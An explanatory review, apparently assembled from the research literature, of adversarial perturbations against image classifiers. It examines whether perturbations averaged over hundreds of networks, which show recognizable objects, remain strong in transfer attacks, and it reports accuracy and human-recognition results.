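# Whether adversarial perturbations that look meaningful to people remain strong against image classifiers

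## Adversarial perturbations, attack strength and visible meaning

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and gives the image one label from a fixed list, such as "tree frog" or "ambulance". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those values, computed to make the classifier give a wrong label. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers study these perturbations because they are a security problem, since a misread road sign could send a car through a junction, and because they provide evidence about which patterns in an image affect a classifier's decisions.

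An adversarial perturbation usually looks like coloured static when shown alone with the contrast turned up, but some methods produce perturbations in which people can pick out a shark or a frog. It is hard to determine whether these perturbations fool classifiers as well as noisy ones do, partly because researchers use both "strong" and "meaningful" in several senses.

### From a gradient to a perturbation

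Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To decide how to change each pixel, the attacker uses the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single pass. The attacker then brightens the pixels with positive values and darkens those with negative values.

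Fooling a classifier is trivial if there is no limit on the change, because anyone can swap in a different picture. Attackers therefore keep the perturbation within a budget, written ε, and measure its size with a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the usual norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives the typical L∞ budget as 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of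 small colour photographs in ten classes.

A perturbation's norm is a rough measure of how noticeable it is to people. Jordan and colleagues point out that people barely notice a slight rotation, yet it can have a large norm because it changes so many pixel values. The norm also doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged in the image. One perturbation can look like static and another with the same norm like a frog, so limiting the norm doesn't determine whether a perturbation looks meaningful.

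Most of the experiments on visible meaning use the same few algorithms, several of which are still standard. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses three of them to test its new classifiers.

**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spend the whole budget in one step. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss $J$:

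$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the fixed weights.

The **Basic Iterative Method (BIM)**, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats the FGSM step many times with a small step size α. It recomputes the gradient each time and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The paper compares the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest ε, 2 on the 255-point pixel scale, but larger values had almost no further effect until ε passed 32. BIM caused more errors than FGSM when ε was below 48, and it made finer changes to the images.

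*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats an attack as a search for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** runs this search in gradient steps, projecting the result back into the allowed set after each one, and it can restart from many random points. FGSM takes a single step on the same problem. BIM is PGD with an L∞ budget and no random start, which is how *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library, describes its own implementation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points ended far apart, at nearly right angles to one another, but with almost the same loss. One image can therefore have many different perturbations of about equal strength, which leaves some room for them to differ in appearance.

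**Carlini-Wagner (CW).** This attack has no fixed budget. It looks for a small perturbation δ that produces a chosen label $t$, by minimizing

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. The term $f$ falls to zero or below once label $t$ has caught up with all the others. The constant $c$ sets how much a wrong label is worth in added size, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that still works. The confidence setting κ makes the search continue until $t$ leads by a margin, which costs extra size.

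*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear near the current image, computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary between labels, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

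### Why small changes add up

A simple classifier might multiply each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. It gives one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. If an image scores 1, an attacker can flip its label by lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, to −1.

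If the signs are instead chosen by coin toss, with the change still 0.02 per pixel, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and its typical size is the square root of 10,000 times 0.0002, or 0.02, so the score stays near 1. The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the aligned one moves the score a hundred times as far. It needs a change of 0.01 per pixel to reach the boundary, while random signs would typically need a change of 1, the whole range from black to white.

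Goodfellow and colleagues show that, with $n$ pixels and an average weight of size $m$, a change of $\epsilon$ at every pixel, aligned with the signs of the weights, moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm stays the same. Random signs also have little effect on real networks. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, added or subtracted 0.02 at random at every pixel of 200 ImageNet photographs. Four networks averaged 82.0% accuracy on the altered photographs and 81.8% on the originals.

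In a linear classifier, the strongest perturbation under an L∞ budget is a picture of the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues examined this picture for a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but they judged it "not readily recognizable" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well the linear example applies to them. Carlini and Wagner found that a network's raw score for the target label changes almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one (correlation above 0.9). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) rejects the linear account, having found that a network passes through more separate linear pieces in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. Both findings can be true, since a path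 with many small bends may still run close to a straight line. The example explains why aligned changes accumulate, but it is a poor guide to exactly how much effect they will have in a given network.

### What "strong" can mean

How much a perturbation reduces accuracy depends heavily on which model is tested. Menn and colleagues computed BIM perturbations on ResNet-50 and set every pixel's change to 0.02 up or down so that all perturbations had equal size. In a white-box attack on ResNet-50 itself, these perturbations cut accuracy from 83.0% to 0.0%. In a transfer attack on three networks not used to compute them, they cut average accuracy from about 81% to 63.3%.

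Gains in attack strength on the source model may not transfer to other models. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that the iterative version of FGSM gained white-box strength but lost some transferability. A plausible reason is that many small steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source model that other models lack. Any claim that a meaningful-looking perturbation is stronger or weaker than a noisy one therefore has to name the test models. Averaging results from the source model and unseen models hides how strong the perturbation is on each.

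The attack's goal also affects how to interpret its success rate. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. On ImageNet that error can be minor, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, an example Kurakin and colleagues give. A targeted attack must produce a particular label, so the same success rate is harder to achieve.

DeepFool measures attacks differently. The attacker always succeeds, and the result is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an image as that size. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averages it over 1,000 images, calls the result perturbation tolerance, and compares it across hundreds of classifiers. A larger value means a more robust classifier, because smaller perturbations failed. Linsley and colleagues call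 these large perturbations "strong", so a finding that stronger perturbations look less meaningful would, in their usage, be about classifiers that are hard to fool. It would not show that making a perturbation meaningful weakens it at a fixed size.

### What "meaningful" can mean

Menn and colleagues call a perturbation meaningful if an object can be recognized in it. They show the perturbation alone, rescaled to make it visible, and ask a person or a classifier to name what it depicts. Others use the word more loosely for any visible structure. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for instance, contrasts "semantically meaningful" perturbations with noise-like ones.

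Linsley and colleagues measure adversarial alignment as the rank correlation between a perturbation and a map from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of an image that matter for recognizing the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The measure depends on where the perturbation falls, so static concentrated on a monkey's face would score well, even though nobody shown the static alone would see a monkey in it.

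A stricter standard requires the perturbation to change what people see in the image, which fits poorly with the usual definition of an attack. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that many applications require the perturbation to leave the content of the image unchanged for a human observer. If a perturbation makes people see a tiger where there was a cat, a classifier that answers "tiger" is hardly making a mistake. Linsley and colleagues treat this as a benefit, arguing that attacks on the features people rely on would also affect people and so be less of a threat. This prediction is based on where the perturbations fall, and only tests on human observers can confirm it.

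Some papers call an attack "perceptually aligned" when its changes are hard to notice, which is nearly the opposite of having visible content. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase this way. Its method blends the outputs of ten existing attacks, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW. It learns the weights of the blend by favoring a low probability for the correct label and a high structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the altered image with those of the original. Against one CIFAR-100 classifier trained to resist attacks, DASH succeeded on 99.77% of images, and its SSIM was 94.43 out of 100. AdvAD, an earlier attack built for the same purpose, succeeded on 79.14%, and its SSIM was 83.18.

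The result shows that an attack can be both strong and inconspicuous. It doesn't show whether people could recognize an object in the perturbation, because an SSIM score can't replace a recognition test. A perturbation can be both inconspicuous and recognizable. For example, a faint frog can be easy to see when shown alone with increased contrast, yet disappear when added to a photograph.

### Why many expected a conflict

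There were several reasons to expect that perturbations would be weaker if they looked meaningful to people. The perturbations that worked looked like noise, including the best possible one for the 3s and 7s. In an influential theory, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the errors to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but are brittle and "incomprehensible to humans". They added that forcing a model's explanations to look interpretable hides features the model really uses, which suggests that making a perturbation readable would remove what makes it work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later described non-robust features as always noise-like, and *OTI* (2026) reports a general belief that perturbations rely heavily on mid- and high-frequency components, which carry an image's fine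 detail. Also, requiring a perturbation to be meaningful shrinks the set an attacker can choose from, so the best meaningful perturbation can never beat the best one overall on the model it was computed for.

That last argument holds for white-box attacks but not for transfer attacks, where the attacker never optimizes against the model under test. The appeal to non-robust features is also incomplete, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that do not directly use such features. Menn and colleagues started from the contrary assumption that a perturbation that fools a well-trained classifier will probably alter features people can recognize. People label training images by those features, so the classifier should rely on them at least in part. On this view, ordinary perturbations already contain recognizable content, but it is hard to see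 because each model's gradient is noisy and each model has learned only some of the features people use.

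## Averaging perturbations over many models

Menn and colleagues test whether ordinary perturbations already contain recognizable objects. They compute perturbations for one image on hundreds of networks and average the results. They attack each network separately, using standard algorithms that don't favor a meaningful appearance. Anything recognizable in the average must therefore come from the individual perturbations or from how the researchers process and display them.

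### Why one model might hide the object

The idea that noise hides the object comes from work on input gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) studied gradient maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter to a classifier but often look speckled. They moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a slightly noisier version that people could not tell apart from it. The network gave the correct label at each step, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They suggested that these local fluctuations mean little and cause much of the speckle. To reduce it, they added random noise to copies of the image, computed a map for each copy and averaged the maps. The averages looked cleaner, although using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

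Averaged perturbations were stronger than single-model ones on networks the attacker had not used. This result doesn't fit another explanation that Smilkov and colleagues considered, that the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. If they were, averaging would remove something the network uses, and an averaged perturbation would look better but work worse.

Menn and colleagues add that each network may miss some identifying features, because its capacity is limited and training rarely finds the best weights. An attack on a network changes only the features that network has learned. One network's perturbation might alter a shark's fin while another's might alter the snout, and only the combination would look like a shark.

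Independent evidence suggests that combining networks captures more of an object than using a single network. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) mapped which parts of each photograph influenced each of 85 networks trained to identify bird species. They then averaged the maps and compared them with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the birds. The average matched the outlines better than any single network's map did, and random groups of 15 networks did nearly as well as all 85. However, these maps only locate important regions, so they can't show whether a perturbation would look like a bird. Each photograph also had one main object, and Li and colleagues found that the averaged map may not match the outline when an image contains several.

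### The averaging procedure

Menn and colleagues borrow the noisy copies from SmoothGrad and add a second average, over models:

$$\bar{\delta}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_i\big(x + N_{ij}\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that an attack computes on source model $i$, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average. $N_{ij}$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $m$ models and $n$ noisy copies of the image per model. The paper calls this the MM+G setting, for multiple models with Gaussian noise. In the MM setting, the attack runs once per model on the image without added noise. The baseline, SM (single model), uses one perturbation computed on ResNet-50.

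The ImageNet experiment used 20 of the 1,000 classes, including great white shark, tree frog, ambulance, teapot and pizza, with the first 10 validation images from each, 200 in all. The researchers downloaded 274 trained networks from PyTorchCV, a public collection, and set aside four for testing: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception. The other 270 were the source models. With 10 noisy copies per model, each averaged perturbation combines 2,700 separate ones.

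Menn and colleagues ran BIM, CW and DeepFool this way as untargeted attacks. BIM had a budget of 0.02 and took 50 steps of 0.0008. DeepFool was so slow that they let it consider only the 10 highest-scoring labels, which cut the computing time a hundredfold. They wanted the noise to alter the perturbations as little as possible, so they used much less than the 10% to 20% of the pixel range that worked best for Smilkov and colleagues. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 for BIM and 0.05 for the other two attacks.

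Even weak noise can interfere with an attack, though. If a noisy copy of a frog photograph already gets the wrong label, DeepFool can't start, because its goal is to change a correct label. Noise can also change which wrong label has the second-highest score, and some attacks aim for that label. The researchers therefore calibrate the network's outputs $f$ by adding a correction:

$$f'(x+N+\delta) = f(x+N+\delta) + \big[f(x) - f(x+N)\big]$$

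Before the attack begins, the perturbation $\delta$ is zero, so every copy's corrected scores equal those for the clean image. The correction stays constant during the attack, so it doesn't change how steeply each score responds to each pixel, and the copies still produce different perturbations. The method assumes that the network is close to linear near the image, so that the noise shifts the scores by about the same amount throughout the attack.

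### Many models or many copies

An example with invented numbers shows why copies of the image can't replace additional models. Suppose that, at some pixel, every perturbation contains the same trace of the object, with a strength of 1. Each model adds its own noise, with a standard deviation of 3, which is identical for every copy run through that model. Each copy adds further noise with a standard deviation of 9. If all the noise is independent, its standard deviation in the average is

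$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{m} + \frac{9^2}{mn}}$$

| Models | Copies per model | Perturbations averaged | Noise left (signal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 3.0 |
| 270 | 1 | 270 | 0.58 |
| 270 | 10 | 2,700 | 0.25 |

Averaging one model's perturbations over noisy copies of an image reduces the noise, but the noise would remain at least three times as large as the signal however many copies were used. Averaging 2,700 perturbations from 270 models instead of one reduces the noise to a quarter of the signal.

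Real networks are less independent than this, because many have related designs and learned from the same photographs. They probably share some quirks, and averaging can't remove quirks they all share. If only a tenth of the networks' perturbations attack a feature, averaging reduces that attack to a tenth of its original strength. Averaging therefore preserves what the networks have in common, whether or not people can recognize it. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also reports that perturbations look more meaningful as the number of models grows, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee this.

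### The masking effect

The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks resemble negatives of the object in the photograph. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. If a pale shark stands out against dark water, for example, a masking perturbation darkens the shark relative to the water, lowering the contrast of the features that identify it. In a roughly linear classifier, the score for "shark" depends on how well the image aligns with the gradient of that score, and weakening these features reduces this alignment.

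In one example, DenseNet-121 labeled a photograph "tree frog" with 87.5% confidence. The averaged perturbation looked like a frog when inverted. Subtracting this frog-like pattern from the photograph changed the label to "African chameleon", with 81.0% confidence. Targeted attacks more often add features of another class, which the paper calls the generation effect.

A masking perturbation does not always show the whole object. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for a car and a bird followed the object's shape, while the one for a dog mainly showed the dog's face.

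People can't see any of this in the raw perturbation, because its values are tiny and have the wrong sign. To display a perturbation from an untargeted attack, Menn and colleagues multiply it by −1, then rescale it so that its mean and standard deviation match those of ImageNet photographs. The rescaling also corrects color distortion left by the averaging.

These choices affect what people see. Smilkov and colleagues found that the way numbers are turned into colors can greatly change how a gradient map looks. Inverting and rescaling can't add a shark that isn't in the perturbation, and single-model perturbations still look like noise in the paper's illustrations. But rescaling can make a very faint shark obvious, so the recognition results below don't measure what a person would notice in the attacked photograph.

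The researchers also skipped a standard step called clipping, which keeps every pixel of the attacked image between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A clipped perturbation can't brighten a white pixel or darken a black one. When its sign is inverted for display, it therefore tends to be bright where the photograph is bright and dark where it is dark, whatever the networks have learned. In the paper's example of a lemon, the colors and outline were closer to the photograph when the perturbations were clipped.

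### How often people and classifiers recognized the object

To measure how well people could recognize the 200 averaged BIM perturbations, Menn and colleagues randomly divided them into four sets of 50. A different group of twelve people labeled each set, choosing from the list of 20 classes. An answer was correct if it matched the label of the original photograph. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group, accuracy averaged 80.7%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

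That is strong evidence that people can recognize objects in these perturbations. Choosing from a list was easier than naming an object from scratch, since someone who saw only a round shape could narrow the options to a few classes, such as baseball, lemon and pizza. But vague hints of shape would hardly be enough to get four out of five right.

The more serious gap is that nobody rated the single-model perturbations, or the averaged ones from CW and DeepFool. Menn and colleagues lacked the resources for a full human test, so they used VGG-16 instead, which was not among the source models. They took the highest-scoring of the 20 classes as its prediction. They also halved the displayed perturbations, because VGG-16 was trained on photographs and classified the perturbations more accurately at that scale.

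VGG-16 recognized 56% of the averaged BIM perturbations and 38% of those from each of the other two attacks. Its accuracy was close to chance on all the single-model perturbations. The researchers ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, where they averaged the scores of four test networks, and on MNIST, where they used one.

| Images | Attack | Recognized, single model (SM) | Recognized, averaged (MM+G) | Chance |
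|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BIM | 5.5% | 56% | 5% |
| ImageNet | CW | 4.5% | 38% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 5% | 38% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 9% | 63% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| MNIST | BIM | 18% | 57% | 10% |
| MNIST | CW | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 17% | 68% | 10% |

A classifier is an imperfect substitute for a person. On the averaged BIM perturbations from ImageNet, people beat VGG-16 by about 25 percentage points, which Menn and colleagues attribute largely to the difference between perturbations and the photographs VGG-16 was trained on. People might therefore do better than chance on single-model perturbations that VGG-16 can't classify. The opposite error is also possible, because a network might pick the right class using patterns that people can't see. The scores show that averaging makes the original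 class much easier for a network to identify, but they don't measure how much it helps people.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 66 source models and 100 noisy copies per model for BIM and CW, which gave 6,600 perturbations per image. For DeepFool, they used only 20 copies per model to save time and doubled the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. DeepFool's low score of 21% may partly reflect these settings.

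The MNIST results are different because a single deep network can produce visible digits without averaging. The researchers used 100 networks as source models, with 20 noisy copies each, and kept one for testing. All the networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. For BIM and DeepFool, averaging removed background noise and made the digits clearer. It did not help with CW, whose single-model perturbations were already clean, and the score fell from 46% to 44%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found an unreadable pattern for handwritten 3s and 7s, but they used a linear classifier, not a deep network.

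The scoring may also understate how readable the MNIST perturbations are. Some of the averages contained a new digit, such as a clear 7 in the CW perturbation for an image of a 1. If the test network classified that perturbation as a 7, the researchers would have counted it as an error.

### Removing the added noise and the gradients

The recognizable shapes might have been a side effect of the Gaussian noise, so Menn and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment without it, in the MM setting. The objects were still visible but less distinct. This is expected if averaging cancels noise in the perturbations, since each average combined only 270 perturbations instead of 2,700. The researchers judged these images by eye and did not report recognition scores for them.

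The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how closely perturbations from different attacks resembled one another. It is 1 when two perturbations have the same pattern and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each photograph, they compared the parts of the perturbations within the object's outline. The average similarity between attacks was 0.13 to 0.31 with a single model, 0.40 to 0.58 with many models, and 0.43 to 0.64 with many models and added noise. Most of the increase came from using many models. BIM, CW and DeepFool search for perturbations in different ways, so this similarity suggests that the averages reflect something about the image and the networks that doesn't depend on the attack algorithm.

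All three of those attacks rely on gradients. To test whether the shapes depend on gradients, the researchers tried two attacks that use only the classifier's output scores.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the attacks. It picks a random square in the image and pushes each color channel within the square up or down to the limit of the budget. It keeps the change only if the correct label's score falls relative to the highest score among the other labels, then tries another square, using smaller squares as the search goes on. The original version starts with vertical stripes, because networks built from convolutional filters are especially sensitive to them. Menn and colleagues started from a blank perturbation instead, so that the stripes would not affect the average. They ran the attack 100 times per model, with a budget of 0.05, and averaged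 about 27,000 perturbations for each image. Each image took about five hours on an RTX 3090 graphics card, so they processed only 40.

The other was the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) presented in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. It limits the number of pixels that change but not the size of each change. The attack starts with random candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and new color. It combines existing candidates into new ones, each of which replaces its parent if it does more to fool the classifier. By changing a single pixel, Su and colleagues fooled a network on 16.04% of their ImageNet test images.

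Menn and colleagues changed three pixels per perturbation and ran the attack 10 times on each model. Three pixels can't depict a frog, so any frog in the average must come from the positions and colors of thousands of pixels. The 2,700 perturbations together alter at most 8,100 pixels, enough to cover about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size. Each averaged perturbation took about 80 hours to compute on a Tesla V100, and the researchers made only 10.

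The masking effect appeared with both attacks. The evidence consists of pictures from small samples, without recognition scores, but it shows that the shapes don't depend on computing gradients.

The averaged perturbations could still depend on how the networks are built rather than on what they have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps of important pixels from a trained network with maps from the same network after they replaced its weights with random ones. With some methods of making these maps, the outline of a bird remained visible even after they randomized many of the layers. They also showed that a single convolutional layer with random weights can act as an edge detector. People can often name an object from its outline alone, so a perturbation recognizable as a bird doesn't prove that the networks learned what a bird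 looks like.

Two findings by Adebayo and colleagues make this explanation less likely for the averaged perturbations. The plain input gradient, which BIM uses, changed substantially when they randomized the weights. Randomizing the weights also scrambled the positive and negative signs in two kinds of map that kept the bird's outline. Patterns with scrambled signs would tend to cancel out across 270 networks, whereas the masking effect consistently produces a negative of the object. Running the same procedure on untrained networks would test the explanation more directly, but Menn and colleagues do not report doing this.

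## How averaged perturbations compare with single-model attacks

Averaged perturbations are far stronger than single-model ones against networks the attacker has not used. Menn and colleagues tested both on four networks that correctly classified 81.8% of the original ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy fell to 63.3% with BIM perturbations from a single network, ResNet-50, and to 13.2% with averaged ones. The 63.3% excludes ResNet-50 itself, against which the single-model attack was stronger than the averaged one.

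### Making the perturbations equal in size

Averaging shrinks a perturbation, because changes with opposite signs cancel. BIM, CW and DeepFool also make changes of different sizes. To put all the perturbations on the same footing, Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value and set its size to 0.02:

$$\delta' = 0.02\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)$$

Every converted perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.02. They also all have the same L2 norm, about 7.8 for a 224-by-224-pixel color image, which has 150,528 values.

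The conversion probably changes BIM perturbations very little. BIM moves each value by 0.0008 per step, so a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of 0.02 after 25 of the 50 steps. If most values end near the limit, converting the average works much like a majority vote. When more of the 2,700 perturbations brighten a pixel than darken it, the final perturbation brightens it by 0.02.

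### Accuracy on the four test networks

The table gives each network's accuracy on the 200 photographs. The single-model (SM) perturbations come from ResNet-50, and the MM+G perturbations are averages over 270 other networks with added noise.

| Perturbation | BN-Inception | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
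| Random noise | 83.0% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| BIM, SM | 64.0% | 58.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| BIM, MM+G | 16.5% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| CW, SM | 77.0% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 7.0% | 77.0% |
| CW, MM+G | 22.0% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 18.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool, SM | 68.0% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 4.5% | 68.3% |
| DeepFool, MM+G | 15.0% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

The published averages do not all cover the same networks. An earlier version of the paper, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), explains that the SM averages exclude ResNet-50. The later version gives the same averages without this explanation. The MM+G averages also match only the other three networks, because including ResNet-50 would give 13.1% for BIM instead of 13.2%. The 81.8% average for the original photographs covers all four.

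On the three unseen networks alone, accuracy on the original photographs was 81.3%. Single-model BIM lowered it by 18 percentage points and averaged BIM by 68. The gap was widest for CW, which lowered accuracy by 4 points in its single-model version and 62 in its averaged version. For DeepFool, the drops were 13 and 66 points. With 200 photographs, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

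On ResNet-50, unlike the other three networks, all three attacks were stronger in their single-model form than when averaged. Single-model BIM reduced its accuracy to 0%, while averaged BIM reduced it to 13.0%. This is expected because only the single-model attack had access to ResNet-50's weights. The averaged perturbations were transfer attacks on all four networks, and they worked about as well on ResNet-50 as on the others. Averaging therefore helps a great deal when an attacker doesn't have the target network, but attacking the network directly is more effective when they do.

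Including ResNet-50 would lower the single-model average from 63.3% to 47.5% and shrink BIM's gap from 50 points to 34. But it would also mix a white-box result with three transfer results, so excluding the network was reasonable. Menn and colleagues do not report how the averaged perturbations performed on any of the 270 networks that contributed to them. Averaging presumably weakens the attack on those networks, since each contributes only 1/270 of the result, but the table lacks the data to estimate by how much.

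### Strength and recognizability change together

The 2022 version concludes that the table "confirms the strong ability of masking in attacking neural networks". The later version claims only that averaged perturbations can still attack networks. The data support the later claim but not the earlier one, because the averaged perturbations differ from the single-model ones in several ways at once. They come from 270 networks instead of one, they use ten noisy copies of each photograph, and people can recognize objects in them. A perturbation that reflects what 270 networks have in common would probably work on another network whether or not people could recognize an object in it.

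Two intermediate conditions could help separate these factors. One is to average over noisy copies of an image using a single network. Menn and colleagues did this in 2022 with 1,000 copies per image, but they used the results to study checkerboard patterns and did not report accuracy. The other is the MM setting, where the objects were less distinct. They did not report the strength of the whole perturbation in that setting either, but the part inside the object's outline was nearly as strong without the noise as with it. This hints that strength doesn't closely follow visibility, but the evidence is weak because they judged the loss of visibility by eye.

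### What the conversion to signs may hide

Single-model CW was only slightly stronger than random noise on the unseen networks, where accuracy was 77.0% under CW and 82.0% under noise. Part of the reason may be the conversion to signs. CW and DeepFool can change some values a lot and others very little, but the conversion turns changes of 0.05 and 0.0001 into the same 0.02.

The results on ResNet-50 suggest that this conversion makes some perturbations less effective. DeepFool normally stops only once the label changes, and its perturbations on GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. The conversion changes every value by 0.02, which is about 4% of the norm of a mid-gray image and so about 20 times as large. Yet ResNet-50 still classified 4.5% of the photographs correctly after the conversion. DeepFool may have run out of steps on a few of these, but on the others the enlarged perturbation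 would have failed where the original had worked.

With a linear classifier, the conversion would do no harm. DeepFool's step has the same signs as the weights, so the conversion would turn it into the strongest perturbation the L∞ budget allows. In a deep network, though, many values in the perturbation may be close to zero, with signs that reflect little more than noise. Averaging makes those signs more reliable, so the conversion may exaggerate how much averaging helps CW. CW trails BIM by about 14 points in the single-model setting and by 6.5 points after averaging.

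CW's weakness has other possible explanations. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) also found that PGD and FGSM perturbations transfer better than those from CW and DeepFool, and suggests that CW and DeepFool perturbations are subtler and more specific to the network under attack. Menn and colleagues made all the perturbations equally large, so only the difference in specificity could explain their result.

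CW's confidence setting, κ, may also matter. The 2022 version gives κ as 0 for untargeted attacks, which lets the attack stop as soon as ResNet-50 changes its label, even if fooling other networks would take a larger perturbation. The later version gives κ as 5 but reports the same accuracies. The 2022 version used 5 only for targeted attacks, so the later text probably lists the wrong value for this table. Because of these doubts about CW, and lesser ones about DeepFool, BIM provides the fairest comparison between single-model and averaged perturbations.

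### Related source networks

The source and test networks all came from one public collection that offers many designs in several sizes, so close variants of the test networks may have contributed to the averaged perturbations. Similarity between architectures may also have affected the single-model results. BIM perturbations from ResNet-50 were most effective against DenseNet-121, which like ResNet-50 has shortcut connections between its layers, and least effective against VGG-16, which has none.

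Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, provide evidence on how much it matters whether the source and target networks belong to the same family. They attacked four networks of one family at a time, with a budget of 16/255, and tested the perturbations on 1,000 images that every network had classified correctly. Perturbations made from four VGG networks fooled DenseNet-121 on 93.5% of the images, and those from four ResNets on 98.2%. Four DenseNets, including DenseNet-121 itself, reached 99.9%. A source network from the target's family is therefore not necessary at this budget. However, the budget is about three times that of Menn and colleagues, and a moderate benefit from using the same family would be hard to detect with success rates this close to 100%.

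The gap is larger between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence. The same single-family attacks fooled the transformer ViT-B on only 45% to 58% of the images. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, perturbations made with three convolutional networks fooled the transformer DeiT-B 58.8% of the time. Adding a fourth convolutional network raised this to at most 66.9%, while adding a transformer raised it to 84.4% or 93.8%, depending on the transformer. The four networks that Menn and colleagues tested are all convolutional, so accuracy may not fall as low as 13.2% on transformers.

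### Stronger attacks from a single network

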